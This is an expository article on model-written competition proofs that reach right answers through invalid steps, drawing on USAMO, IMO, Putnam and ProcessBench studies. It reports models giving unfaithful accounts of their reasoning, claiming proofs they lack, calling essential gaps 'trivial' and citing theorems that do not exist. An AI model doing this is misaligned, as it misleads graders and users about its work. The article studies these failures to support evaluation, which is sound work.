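# Right Answers from Invalid Steps in Model-Written Mathematical Proofs

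## What it means for a right answer to rest on an invalid step

Some of the full solutions that language models write to hard mathematics problems end in the correct answer even though one of the steps does not follow. This pattern is older than the models, and a simple fraction illustrates it. Striking out the 6s in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is correct. But the method is invalid, because striking out the 2s in 12/24 also leaves 1/4, and 12/24 equals 1/2.

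Mathematicians call cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 anomalous cancellation. According to Weisstein's *Anomalous Cancellation*, it works for only four proper fractions with two-digit numerators and denominators, which are 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. The fraction (10a + b)/(10b + c) equals a/c exactly when 9ac + bc = 10ab, and with a = 1, b = 6 and c = 4 both sides are 60. Someone who checked that equation before cancelling would have a sound derivation of 1/4, so the answer alone doesn't show whether anyone checked. Readers easily miss an unchecked step like this. In the foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), the mathematician Doron Zeilberger retells the story of a lecturer who cancelled the 6s in front of a class of engineering students and heard no objection for more than a minute and a half.

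### Problems, steps and texts

A final-answer problem, such as reducing 16/64, has a result (a number, set or formula) that a reader can check without reading the derivation. On a proof problem, graders mark the whole argument, even if the problem also asks for an answer.

Three proof competitions recur in research on model-written mathematics. The William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition, run by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), gives undergraduates six hours for twelve problems. MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026) lists a median score of 2 out of 120. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), also an MAA competition, gives invited high-school students nine hours over two days for six problems. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) brings together national teams of high-school students for six problems worth 7 points each.

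All three demand the argument as well as the result. MAA's *Putnam Instructions for Supervisors* (2025) includes a rule, which supervisors read out, that participants should present all necessary steps of a proof. Under MAA's *USAMO USAJMO 2024* (2024), USAMO students must prove every claim they make to earn full credit, and should include details when in doubt. Yet many of these problems also ask for something checkable, such as all the integers n for which an equation has a solution. A researcher who compares only that result with the key treats a proof problem as a final-answer problem, and so counts as correct a solution that would earn few points from a competition grader.

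A step is a unit of a written solution that makes a claim based on what came before. *FaithformBench* (2026), a test of programs that translate informal mathematics into formal language, defines a step in nearly the same way, as a piece of text that asserts a conclusion based on some assumptions. "Let us try small cases" is not a step because it asserts nothing.

A step is invalid if it is false, does not follow from what precedes it, or leaves out a justification that the proof needs. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a model-written solution with all three faults. The problem asks for every pair of functions f and g on the positive integers that satisfy a certain equation, in which f²(n) means f applied twice. After two failed guesses, the model tries the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without giving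 a reason for the choice. It checks the pair only at n = 1 and declares it a solution. Then, to show that no other pair works, it computes f²(n) as n² when the correct value is n. If f²(n) were n², the model's own pair would not satisfy the equation, but the model still gives that pair as the only solution, which is the right answer.

Omission is the hardest of these faults to judge, because how much justification a proof needs depends on who is reading, whereas a false equation is false for everyone. A USAMO contestant can lose points for a gap that a specialist would fill without noticing.

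Many current models produce two texts, so it also matters which one is judged. The reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, is the text a model produces while working on the problem. The write-up is the solution it presents to the reader. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) calls the trace a thinking draft and describes a model's output as that draft, then an optional explanation, then the answer. For a model with no separate thinking stage, one text serves as both trace and write-up.

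A model's write-up may omit a case that its reasoning trace covers, or include reasoning that the trace lacks. The model may also try an approach in the trace, find it wrong and go back, and the answer does not rest on an error that the model has withdrawn. The statement "the model's proof is invalid" is therefore incomplete unless it is clear whether "proof" means the trace or the write-up.

### Valid and faithful

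Validity and faithfulness are separate properties of a written derivation, though people often confuse them. A derivation is valid when every step follows, which a competent reader can check from the text alone, no matter who or what wrote it. It is faithful when it reflects how the model actually reached its answer, and the text is seldom enough to establish that. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) separates the two because a trace may reflect exactly what the model relied on and still be incorrect.

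All four combinations are possible. Suppose the problem is to add up the first 100 odd numbers, for which the answer is 10,000.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The model pairs 1 with 199, 3 with 197 and so on, gets 50 pairs of 200, and reaches 10,000 that way. | The model recalls 10,000 from its training data, then writes out the same pairing argument. |
| Invalid | The model finds that the first one, two and three odd numbers add up to 1, 4 and 9, guesses the rule n², and writes that it is guessing. | The model recalls 10,000, then writes that the sums 1, 4 and 9 prove the rule n². |

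The two valid solutions can match word for word, and a grader should then give them the same mark, because the proof is valid whatever its origin. An invalid step is not in itself a sign of unfaithfulness. When the model guesses and admits it, its solution fails as a proof, since three cases do not establish a rule for all n, but it is an accurate account of where the answer came from. A program that really did strike out the 6s in 16/64, and showed itself doing so, would belong in the same cell.

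Unfaithful explanations have been documented for both valid and invalid reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. Part of the computation was a kind of lookup for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When asked how it got the sum, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying, which is a valid method but leaves out the lookup. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026), which studies Putnam problems among other things, includes an invalid solution in which a model tries a single set of numbers and then reports a "careful examination of the constraints".

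Warnings against confusing these questions predate reasoning models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished faithful explanations from plausible ones, which convince people. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu, with the caution that a faithful explanation need not be a correct argument for the task. Plausibility also differs from validity, as the example of the engineering students shows.

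"Faithfulness" does not yet have a settled meaning, though, so readers have to check what a faithfulness score measures. *C2-Faith* (2026) instructs a model grader (a language model that marks a solution or its steps) to call a step unfaithful if it does not logically follow from the previous steps, which is a test of validity. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) instructs its grader to judge whether the reasoning would lead to the stated answer, so a coherent derivation of a wrong answer can earn the top label. *FaithformBench* applies the word to translation into formal statements. A faithful translation of an invalid argument must be a false formal statement, so a program that quietly repairs the argument has failed.

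Barez and colleagues come close to the sense used in the table. They list four requirements for a faithful explanation. Its steps must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on them, no critical cause may be missing, and the reasoning should be sound. They add that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason incorrectly, but then call all four requirements jointly necessary. These statements conflict. It is better to treat soundness as optional, because otherwise an honest report of a bad guess could not be faithful.

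### Rival explanations

When a right answer follows an invalid step, a judge has five explanations to tell apart.

A proof with an invalid step may still reach the right answer through luck or errors that cancel. Mang and colleagues give the example of a model that computes x = −5 when the true value is 5, on a problem that asks only for the absolute value of x. A lucky guess is less likely when there are more possible answers. A blind guess has an even chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, but a one-in-a-thousand chance on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

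An invalid step is harder to spot when it relies on a heuristic that usually works, because it gives the right answer more dependably than luck would. When asked for the largest possible area of a triangle under some condition, a model may assume without proof that the triangle is equilateral, which is true in many such problems. A model may also assume that a pattern in small cases continues, but a pattern can hold for many cases before it fails. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every integer n from 0 to 39, but equals 41 × 41 at n = 40.

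A model can recall a right answer from its training data without doing any mathematics. Past competition problems and their answers are public, and Kedlaya's *Putnam Archive* posts problems and solutions for each new exam. A model trained on such pages may remember the answer but not the argument, and then write loosely connected steps until it reaches that answer.

The model may also have done useful work that it never wrote down. A language model does a great deal of computation to produce each word, but only the word appears in the text. Barez and colleagues describe a solution in which the model gives the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and a few lines later uses 13 without mentioning a correction, so the 13 did not come from the written calculation. More generally, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that an invalid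 trace does not rule out useful internal reasoning.

Last, the reasoning may be sound but the write-up careless. For example, the model may rule out x = 0 in its trace, then divide by x in its solution without mentioning that x is nonzero. People often do this when they write mathematics. A reader can resolve it by checking the trace or asking for the missing line.

These explanations of what happened inside the model do not correspond one to one with the kinds of error on the page. Mang and colleagues sort flawed solutions with right answers into six kinds: a rule inferred from a few cases, an error that does not affect the answer, an operation applied without checking its conditions, an unproved assumption, a numerical coincidence (their example is 16/64), and what they call a miracle step, where a correct expression appears with no derivation. A miracle step is equally consistent with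 recall, unwritten computation and a careless write-up, and the solution itself may not show which occurred. The model's performance on other problems could help distinguish them, because recall is no help on an unpublished problem, whereas a model with a working but unwritten method might solve it.

One reason to take all five seriously is how models are trained. An outcome reward is a training signal that depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so cancelling the 6s receives the same reward as dividing top and bottom by 16. Puduppully and colleagues note that prominent published recipes for training reasoning models rely mainly on outcome rewards.

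### What a judge has to do, in order

1. Check the final answer. If it is wrong, the invalid step may simply be the mistake that caused it, and there is no right answer to explain.
2. Settle which text is under judgement, the write-up or the reasoning trace, and how much justification the problem calls for.
3. Read the steps in order and mark the first invalid one. Over a collection of solutions with correct final answers, the share that contain at least one invalid step is the process error rate.
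4. Decide whether the answer depends on that step. A false side remark or an abandoned attempt may be untidy and nothing worse. Arcuschin and colleagues also take things in this order: they keep only solutions with correct answers, pick out the steps that the stated argument needs, and then examine those.
5. Look for an admission. A clearly illogical step that the answer depends on and that the model never admits is an unacknowledged shortcut, or in the wording of Arcuschin and colleagues an "unfaithful illogical shortcut".
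6. Experiment on the model. One can ask for the answer with no steps at all, or change a step and see whether the answer changes with it.

Someone who only has to accept or reject a proof can stop at the invalid step, because the step stays invalid however the model found the answer. A claim about how the model found the answer requires experiments as well as a reading of the proof.

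## Grading whole proofs by hand

An answer key can show that a model's final answer is right, but someone who understands the problem has to read the proof to check whether it holds. Several groups recruited judges to do this in 2025, mostly former olympiad contestants. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had eleven models attempt that year's USAMO, and members of the same group reused the procedure on later contests.

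The models in these studies are old, and their scores are out of date. The best of them earned 30% of the marks on the 2025 USAMO, while *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned 98% on the 2026 problems. The grading methods are less dated. The 2025 solutions also include many right answers with bad proofs, whereas a set of solutions that scores 98% can include few.

### How the judges marked the USAMO

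Petrov and colleagues wanted problems that could not have been in any model's training data, so they ran their first models within hours of the problems' release in March 2025. This safeguard did not cover three of the four best scorers, including the top one, because they came out after the problems were public.

Each model attempted each of the six problems four times, producing 24 solutions per model and 264 in all. The prompt specified that human judges would grade the proof, that it should include every step, and that stating the result alone would not be enough, so skipping steps violated the instructions.

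The USAMO's organisers don't publish standard solutions or marking schemes, so the team collected solutions from community sources, mainly the forums of Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. They checked these solutions and wrote a 7-point marking scheme for each problem. Problem 1, for example, asks for a proof that every digit of nᵏ, written in base 2n, is greater than a chosen number d for every large enough odd n. A solution earned 1 point for a formula for each digit, 3 for rewriting the formula in a form that can be estimated, 2 for the estimate and 1 for finishing the argument. Judges could also give points for approaches that the scheme did not cover.

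There were four judges, each a former member of a national IMO team or a contestant who had reached the last stage of selection for one. They practised on three problems from the 2024 USAMO. Two judges then marked each problem independently and justified every partial mark in writing. They also noted where each solution first went wrong, and put that first failure into one of four classes:

- Logic, meaning a fallacy or an unjustified leap. On Problem 2, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 established a claim for one index and then asserted it for all of them.
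- Assumption, meaning an unproved or false premise on which later steps rest. On Problem 4, a geometry problem, OpenAI's o3-mini took for granted that a point lies outside a certain circle, which is false.
- Creativity, meaning a strategy that could never have worked. Problem 3 describes a game between Alice and Bob, and most models set out to prove that Bob wins, although Alice has a winning strategy.
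- Algebra or arithmetic, meaning a miscalculation serious enough to damage the proof.

Each solution received one label, for its first error, which is sensible because later steps often inherit that mistake. ProcessBench, a set of solutions for testing model graders, also marks the earliest error. Logic was the most common label. Most models calculated well, and only the original version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, made noticeably more algebraic and arithmetic errors than the rest.

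### What the judges did not see

The team gave the judges only the write-ups, with the reasoning traces and the models' names removed, but the solutions from five models added to the study late were not fully anonymous.

Grading only the write-up is a fair test of whether a model can write a proof, because a contestant's scratch paper earns no marks either. But it does not show what the model had worked out. If a write-up calls a step trivial without proving it, the model may have proved the step in its trace, or it may never have had a proof. The judge deducts the same marks and records the same label in both cases. When a right answer follows a false step, the judge also cannot tell how the model reached it.

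Petrov and colleagues describe their error analysis as an analysis of "reasoning traces", which can mislead readers. The judges analysed the models' written proofs, and their labels classify faults in those proofs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro comes closest to an exception, because it sometimes included its whole thought process in the proof.

### Scores and habits

The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 came first with an average of 12.6 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini averaged 9.1 and 8.0. None of the other seven models averaged more than 2.0. Most of the points came from Problems 1 and 4, the two easiest. The judges gave full marks to only one of the 168 solutions from the seven weaker models, an attempt by xAI's Grok 3 at Problem 1.

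A model's confident tone is no evidence that its proof is complete. Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models almost always wrote as if they had solved it. Petrov and colleagues mention two exceptions, both attempts at Problem 2 in which o3 admitted that it could not give a rigorous solution. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) looked at more than 1,700 incorrect proofs and found an admission of failure in only 114, all but five of them by o3. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that newer models still frequently claim to prove false statements drawn from research papers.

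Models also generalised from small or special cases. Problem 2 asks for a proof that every polynomial of a certain kind has a non-real root. Google's Flash-Thinking assumed that all the roots were real, derived a contradiction for the single polynomial with roots 1, 2, …, n, and treated this as a proof of the general claim.

In other write-ups, the model o3-mini often hid a gap by calling a step "trivial" when the whole proof depended on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to cite theorems that do not exist, and all four of its attempts at Problem 6 refer to works the judges could not find. An invented citation takes a judge longer to check than an obvious gap, because the judge has to search for the theorem.

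### Problem 5, where the answer is easier than the proof

Most USAMO problems that year asked only for a proof, but Problem 5 also had a checkable answer. It asks for every positive integer k such that, for all n ≥ 1, the average of the kth powers of the n + 1 entries in row n of Pascal's triangle is a whole number. The answer is all even k.

Half of the proof takes a few lines. Row 2 is 1, 2, 1, so its average is (2ᵏ + 2)/3, which is 4/3, 2, 10/3 and 6 for k = 1, 2, 3 and 4. Successive powers of 2 leave remainders of 2 and 1 in turn when divided by 3, so this average is a whole number only when k is even, and every odd k fails. Rows 3 and 4 give whole numbers for k = 2 (5 and 14) and k = 4 (41 and 362), so anyone who has got this far will guess the right answer.

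One proof that every even k works in every row starts with a prime p that divides n + 1, where pᵉ is the highest power of p that does. Apart from a possible minus sign, each entry of row n leaves the same remainder on division by pᵉ as some entry of a shorter row, number (n + 1)/p − 1. Each entry of the short row matches p entries of the long one. Raising to an even power removes the minus signs, so the sum for row n leaves the same remainder as p times the sum for the short row. Applying this e times shows that pᵉ divides the sum for row n, and repeating the argument for every prime factor of n + 1 shows that n + 1 divides the sum. The argument fails for odd k because the minus signs remain.

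None of the eleven models averaged more than 0.3 out of 7 on this problem, and eight averaged zero. A zero could mean a wrong answer or a right answer that was not proved. Petrov and colleagues do not report how many of the 44 attempts gave the right answer, the even numbers, so a process error rate cannot be calculated from these marks.

At least one attempt went wrong before reaching the answer. The original DeepSeek-R1 ruled out k = 4 because it miscalculated the sum of the fourth powers in row 7 as 1,894,391, which is not divisible by 8. The correct sum is 3,395,016, which is 8 × 424,377. The mistake was easy to catch because the wrong total is odd, while the row's eight entries read the same in both directions and so must give an even sum.

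In one attempt at Problem 5, QwQ, a model from the Chinese developer Qwen, correctly concluded that the expression is a whole number exactly when k is even. It then wrote that the problem required a boxed answer and that "the minimal solution is typically expected", and put only 2 in the box. Neither the problem nor the prompt had asked for a box. Petrov and colleagues attribute the habit of boxing answers to outcome rewards, which a program computes by reading the boxed answer. Such a program would have marked this attempt wrong, even though the correct set appears a few lines above the box. QwQ averaged zero on Problem 5, so the human judges gave its proof no credit either.

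### Answers and proofs to the same problems

Petrov and colleagues contrast the models' low USAMO scores with their excellent results on the AIME, a final-answer contest. The gap arises both because the USAMO requires proofs and because its problems are harder, and the comparison cannot separate these two causes. To isolate the effect of requiring a proof, researchers have to check both the answer and the argument on the same problem.

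In *Brains vs. Bytes*, Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025) had seven evaluators grade models' solutions to 455 problems from the 2009 to 2023 IMO Shortlists, the pool from which the IMO's six problems come each year. The evaluators were former national olympiad medallists, or had or were pursuing a relevant doctorate. They marked each solution correct, partially correct or incorrect. No model had more than 3.8% of its solutions marked correct. For problems with a definite final answer, the evaluators also recorded whether the model had found it.

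The paper illustrates the typical failure with a short exchange. The problem is to find all functions f on the real numbers such that f(x² − y²) = xf(x) − yf(y). The solution consists of trying simple forms, finding that f(x) = kx works, and giving that as the answer. The answer is right, but the solution shows only that these functions satisfy the equation. It omits the harder half of the proof, which is showing that no other functions do.

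Two numbers measure how often models gave right answers with incorrect proofs. Let A be the share of problems on which a model gives the right answer, and V the share on which it gives the right answer with a correct proof. The drop in accuracy when proofs are required is A − V. The process error rate is (A − V)/A, the share of right answers that come with incorrect proofs. A model with 90% right answers and 60% correct proofs has a drop of 30 points and a process error rate of 33%. A model with 40% right answers and 10% correct proofs has the same drop but a process error rate of 75%.

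In the table, the first two columns of figures are results from Mahdavi and colleagues, and the last two follow from them by arithmetic.

| Model | Right final answer | Correct solution, among right answers | Drop in accuracy (points) | Process error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.2% | 0% | 63.2 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 43.8% | 0% | 43.8 | 100% |
| o1 | 30.8% | 12.5% | 27.0 | 87.5% |
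| o1-mini | 35.0% | 0% | 35.0 | 100% |
| o3-mini | 48.3% | 14.3% | 41.4 | 85.7% |

The two measures rank the models differently. o1-mini had a smaller drop in accuracy than o3-mini, but none of its right answers came with a correct proof, while some of o3-mini's did. The drop can be small even when the proofs are bad, because a model that rarely finds the right answer has little accuracy to lose.

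These rates probably come from a small number of solutions. A rate of 12.5% could be one correct proof among eight right answers, and 14.3% could be one among seven. The evidence that most right answers lacked a correct proof is still strong, because this was true of all five models.

Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that the models relied on heuristics, shortcuts and educated guesses. The pattern of errors gives this some support. Arguing from examples and solving by trial and error were more common on problems with a final answer, where a guess can succeed, while invented facts and unsupported proposals were more common on problems without one. But the researchers also looked at the thinking that DeepSeek and Gemini display, which suggested that some unsupported claims arose because the model had trouble deciding which of its calculations to include in the write-up, and so would be careless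 writing rather than guesses.

Dekoninck and colleagues compared answers with proofs for newer models and on easier problems. Their corpus contains 5,062 proofs by six models, covering 1,010 problems. Thirteen judges with olympiad backgrounds marked each proof as correct or incorrect, and 43% were correct. For the comparison, the team had the models write full proofs for 112 problems from four 2025 contests that ask only for answers, including the AIME. The team kept only solutions with the right final answer, generating new ones where necessary, and had the judges read those.

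Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 found the right final answers about equally often. When a correct proof was also required, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only about 8% of its final-answer accuracy, while o3 lost almost 30%.

o3's process error rate depends on how its reported drop and proof score are interpreted. Dekoninck and colleagues report that 59.5% of its answers contained a correct proof. If the drop of almost 30% is in percentage points, o3's accuracy was a little under 90%, and about a third of its right answers lacked a correct proof. If the drop is a fraction of the original accuracy, the process error rate is just under 30%. If 59.5% refers only to right answers, the rate is 40.5%. A rate between 30% and a third is the likeliest reading, because the paper compares final-answer accuracy with a stricter score that also requires a valid proof. The distinction hardly matters for Gemini 2.5 Pro, since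 a drop of 8 points gives a rate between 8% and 10% for any accuracy from 80% to 100%.

Generating new solutions until one has the right answer may also raise the rate. A right answer that a model finds only once in five tries is more likely to be lucky, and this method includes it in the sample. Within these 112 problems, incorrect proofs were more common on harder problems, and most common in geometry. That helps explain why the rates are so much lower than on the IMO Shortlist. Because a process error rate describes a model on a particular set of problems, any report of the rate should name the set.

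The corpus also gives an idea of how reliable human marks are. Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904 and p is about 5%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because most disagreements arose when one judge overlooked an error, and an error subtle enough for one good reader to miss may well be missed by two. If both judges miss such errors, they agree on the wrong mark, and the true error rate is higher than 5%.

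### The IMO and the Putnam in 2025

Researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, who maintain the public leaderboard MathArena, applied the USAMO procedure to the 2025 IMO. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) report in *MathArena* that two judges independently graded each anonymised solution, using schemes modelled on the competition's own. GPT-5 came first with 16.0 points out of 42, three short of a bronze medal, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.3. GPT-5 averaged 6.8 out of 7 on Problem 5 and zero on Problems 2 and 6.

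The judges saw only proofs that the models had selected from their own output. For each solution it submitted, a model wrote 32 proofs, compared them in a knockout tournament that it refereed itself, and submitted the winner. One judge looked through some of the raw proofs and estimated that without this selection the scores would have fallen below 10%. The same judge noticed that some of the rejected proofs seemed more coherent than the winners but contained more factual errors, so in those cases the model had chosen the more accurate proof.

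The May version of DeepSeek-R1 led on the USAMO with 12.6 points but came last of the six models at the IMO with 2.9. It was released after the USAMO problems became public and before the IMO, so one possible explanation is that its training data included the USAMO problems. Another is chance, because six problems are too few to rank models finely. In the USAMO study, a statistical test separated the top four models from the others but could not rank the models within either group.

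The models did better on undergraduate problems. Four mathematicians worked with Google DeepMind to write 96 new problems in the style of the Putnam, and DeepMind published them with solutions by six models. The mathematicians marked the 576 solutions out of 10 and describe their marking in *Putnam-like dataset summary* (Bieganowski, Skiba and colleagues, 2025). Almost half the solutions received full marks. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 8.7, and the original DeepSeek-R1 came last with 4.5. Every model did worse when the mathematicians used the same criteria to mark its solutions to the real 2024 Putnam. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 7.2 and DeepSeek-R1 to 1.1.

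The prompt may partly explain DeepSeek-R1's poor results. It contained only the problem and didn't ask for a full proof, but the judges graded as they would in a competition and expected every step. DeepSeek-R1 often gave a sketch. Petrov and colleagues had asked for all the steps, so an omission in their study is better evidence of a gap in the model's argument.

Bieganowski and colleagues suspect that right answers with unjustified numerical approximations lowered the marks in mathematical analysis, but they did not count such cases. They also observe that Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were nearly all completely right or completely wrong, and infer that when this model can give the correct answer, its reasoning is rigorous. The marks do not establish this, because a right answer with a worthless argument would score close to zero and be grouped with the completely wrong solutions. Identifying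 such answers would require a separate record of the final answers.

### Who marked the 2026 results

By 2026 the best models scored close to full marks on these contests, and models also did part of the grading. MathArena had a jury of models grade the solutions to the 2026 USAMO, and its researchers then reviewed each one by hand. GPT-5.5 scored 98% under this process, losing about one of the 42 points available across the six problems.

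*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) reports tests of five models on the 2026 IMO, whose problems were released after all five models' training data ended. Each proof was audited by a different model from the one that wrote it, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed the contest both in Anthropic's own coding agent and in AutoFyn, a rival program for running models on long tasks. Weaker models did not solve Problem 3 in any of their 18 runs with these two programs.

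*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes another entry marked by official IMO graders, a system built from three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra that wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language. It scored 30 points, one above the gold-medal threshold, with full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. Two separate sets of model graders had put the total at roughly 32. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where the model graders gave about 4 points combined and the officials gave 2.

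An error of that size does not undermine the broad comparison with 2025, because no plausible leniency could turn 12.6 points into 41, and people reviewed all of MathArena's 2026 marks. It does matter when comparing two models a few points apart, and it matters most when looking for invalid steps, because graders are most likely to be generous with a convincing proof of a hard problem that does not quite work. A person checking a mark that a model has already given may also be less alert than one grading from scratch, so a reviewed mark is not quite equivalent to an independent human mark.

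The question did not arise in two other contests in MathArena's programme. The official jury of the 2025 Putnam agreed to mark six sets of solutions, knowing that models had written them. The jury of the Miklós Schweitzer, a Hungarian competition for university students, marked one set without knowing that a model had written it. Blind marking by the official jury is the cleanest arrangement, though organisers can hardly offer it to every developer.

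### Where to draw the line

All of these judges had to decide how much a proof may leave out. Dekoninck and colleagues told theirs to accept any proof that would earn at least 5 points out of 7. A proof could still pass with a small calculation error, a missing edge case that was easy to settle, or a skipped step that followed with little work. It failed if it called a step trivial when the step was not immediately obvious, left out heavy algebra, or cited a theorem that a quick search could not find.

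Under those guidelines, judges who could not see the reasoning trace were also to assume that a model did not know how to derive any step it called trivial, because the models had been told not to skip any steps. This rule is reasonable for grading, but it assumes that the model could not derive the step, so a corpus labelled this way cannot later serve as evidence that models were unable to fill their gaps.

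*AutoFyn Technical Report* sets a much harsher standard. A proof earns 7 points only if it is complete, and 0 if it leaves any essential step unproved. The official IMO graders give partial credit, which the Nemotron system needed for its gold medal. Without its single points on Problems 3 and 6, it would have scored 28, one below the gold threshold. Under the report's standard, the seven weaker models at the 2025 USAMO would have lost nearly all their points. Six of them had no perfect solution, and Grok 3, which had one in four runs, would have averaged 1.75 points.

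First Proof, a test of models on research-level questions, grades proofs by whether they deserve the verdict "accept with minor revisions". Research mathematicians are used to this standard, which journal referees apply when the argument holds and the author can fix its flaws.

Two teams can agree on every fault in a proof and still grade it differently. For example, a solution to Problem 1 of the 2025 USAMO might be complete except for showing that nᵏ has at most k digits in base 2n. The missing line is short, since nᵏ is smaller than (2n)ᵏ. The solution gets 6 out of 7 under the scheme that Petrov and colleagues used, but it is correct under the guidelines of Dekoninck and colleagues. A referee would probably ask for the line and accept the paper. Under the all-or-nothing standard, the grade depends on whether the auditor considers the missing line essential. A strict count of invalid steps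 includes omissions, so the solution has one.

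## Finding the first wrong step

A mark out of 7 sums up a whole proof, but to see how a bad argument led to a right answer, a reader has to find where the argument first fails. Annotators read a solution one step at a time and record the earliest invalid step, or that there is none. With enough of these labels, researchers can calculate a process error rate and test whether model graders find the same errors as people. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) published 3,400 labelled solutions in *ProcessBench*, and much of the later research relies on them.

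### Why annotators stop at the earliest error

One ProcessBench problem is to find the whole number n from 0 to 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model, correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°. It then replaces cos 208° with cos(−28°), using the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), whose two sides have opposite signs. Next it replaces cos(−28°) with cos 28°, since cosine is an even function. The correct answer is 152, because cos θ = cos(360° − θ).

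Annotators could reasonably disagree about the step from cos(−28°) to cos 28°. The identity is true and the step follows from the line before it, but that line should not be there. Zheng and colleagues avoid the dispute by asking only for the earliest error, which here is the false claim about 180° − θ. Every step before that claim is sound, so annotators can judge it without having to account for earlier mistakes.

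The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) lists other test sets that use the same convention, including MR-GSM8K and MR-MATH for mathematics and BIG-Bench Mistake for logic puzzles. The convention saves labour, but the labels don't record what happens after the first error. A solution with one slip in its third step gets the same label as one that goes wrong there and makes five more mistakes.

### Building ProcessBench

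The problems come from four public test sets. GSM8K has grade-school word problems, MATH has competition problems, and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH have harder problems, many at olympiad level. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, wrote the solutions. For the two hardest sets, Zheng and colleagues dropped the less accurate models and kept eight.

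Some models start a new paragraph at almost every line, while others pack several deductions into one, so "the error is in paragraph 3" could refer to a single equation or to half the solution. To make the steps comparable, the team removed all the line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones between logically complete steps. The model altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of solutions, and the team dropped any solution whose final answer changed.

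Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also compared the final answers with the reference answers. The team then chose 200 solutions with right answers and 200 with wrong answers from GSM8K, and 500 of each from each of the other three sets.

The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had to pass an examination, but they hesitated when they did not know how to solve a problem themselves, which made their work slower and less accurate. The team therefore gave them the reference solutions and told them to keep checking every step.

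Three annotators read each solution. If their labels were not all the same, the team added a fourth annotator and, if necessary, a fifth, until three labels matched. The team discarded solutions for which five annotators could not produce three matching labels, as well as the few (under 1%) that had a wrong answer but no error the annotators could find. In total, it discarded about 30% of the solutions.

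The instructions described four kinds of error:

- Mathematical errors, such as a miscalculation or a misapplied formula.
- Logical errors, such as an invalid deduction or an unwarranted assumption.
- Conceptual errors, where the solution misunderstands the problem or a mathematical idea.
- Completeness errors, where the solution lacks a condition or justification that it needs in order to be valid.

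This list was a guide, and annotators could use their own judgement. Unlike the judges of the 2025 USAMO, they did not record which kind of error they found.

### How many right answers had an invalid step

| Problem set | Solutions with a right answer | Of these, with an invalid step | Process error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
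| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The share of right answers that contain a wrong step rises with difficulty, from one in 29 on GSM8K to more than half on Omni-MATH. This difference is too large to be due to chance. The margin of error for Omni-MATH is about 4 percentage points either way, and the GSM8K rate is unlikely to be above 7%, even though it is based on only seven cases. Zheng and colleagues found the same rise for every model, and no model had a notably higher rate than the others. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), by members of the same team, reports the same pattern in annotated right answers from a single model.

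The exact percentages are less reliable than the trend. Missing justifications count as errors, so a stricter standard for what a solution may omit would raise every percentage. The annotators did not record the type of each error, so nobody can recalculate the rates with omissions excluded.

The discarded solutions probably included more flawed ones (those with an invalid step) than sound ones. Annotators who correctly judge a sound solution all give the same label, but annotators of a flawed one must also agree on where it first fails. Five annotators could all reject a solution but split 2–2–1 over the location, and it would be discarded. Among the Omni-MATH solutions that were kept, the first three annotators agreed on 80.1% of the sound ones but only 47.8% of the flawed ones.

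A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. If the team discarded 30% of the right-answer solutions from Omni-MATH, it started with about 714 and discarded 214. The process error rate for all 714 would be 36% if every discarded solution was sound, and 66% if every one was flawed. The higher end is more plausible, for the reason just given, but the published figures are not enough to determine the actual rate.

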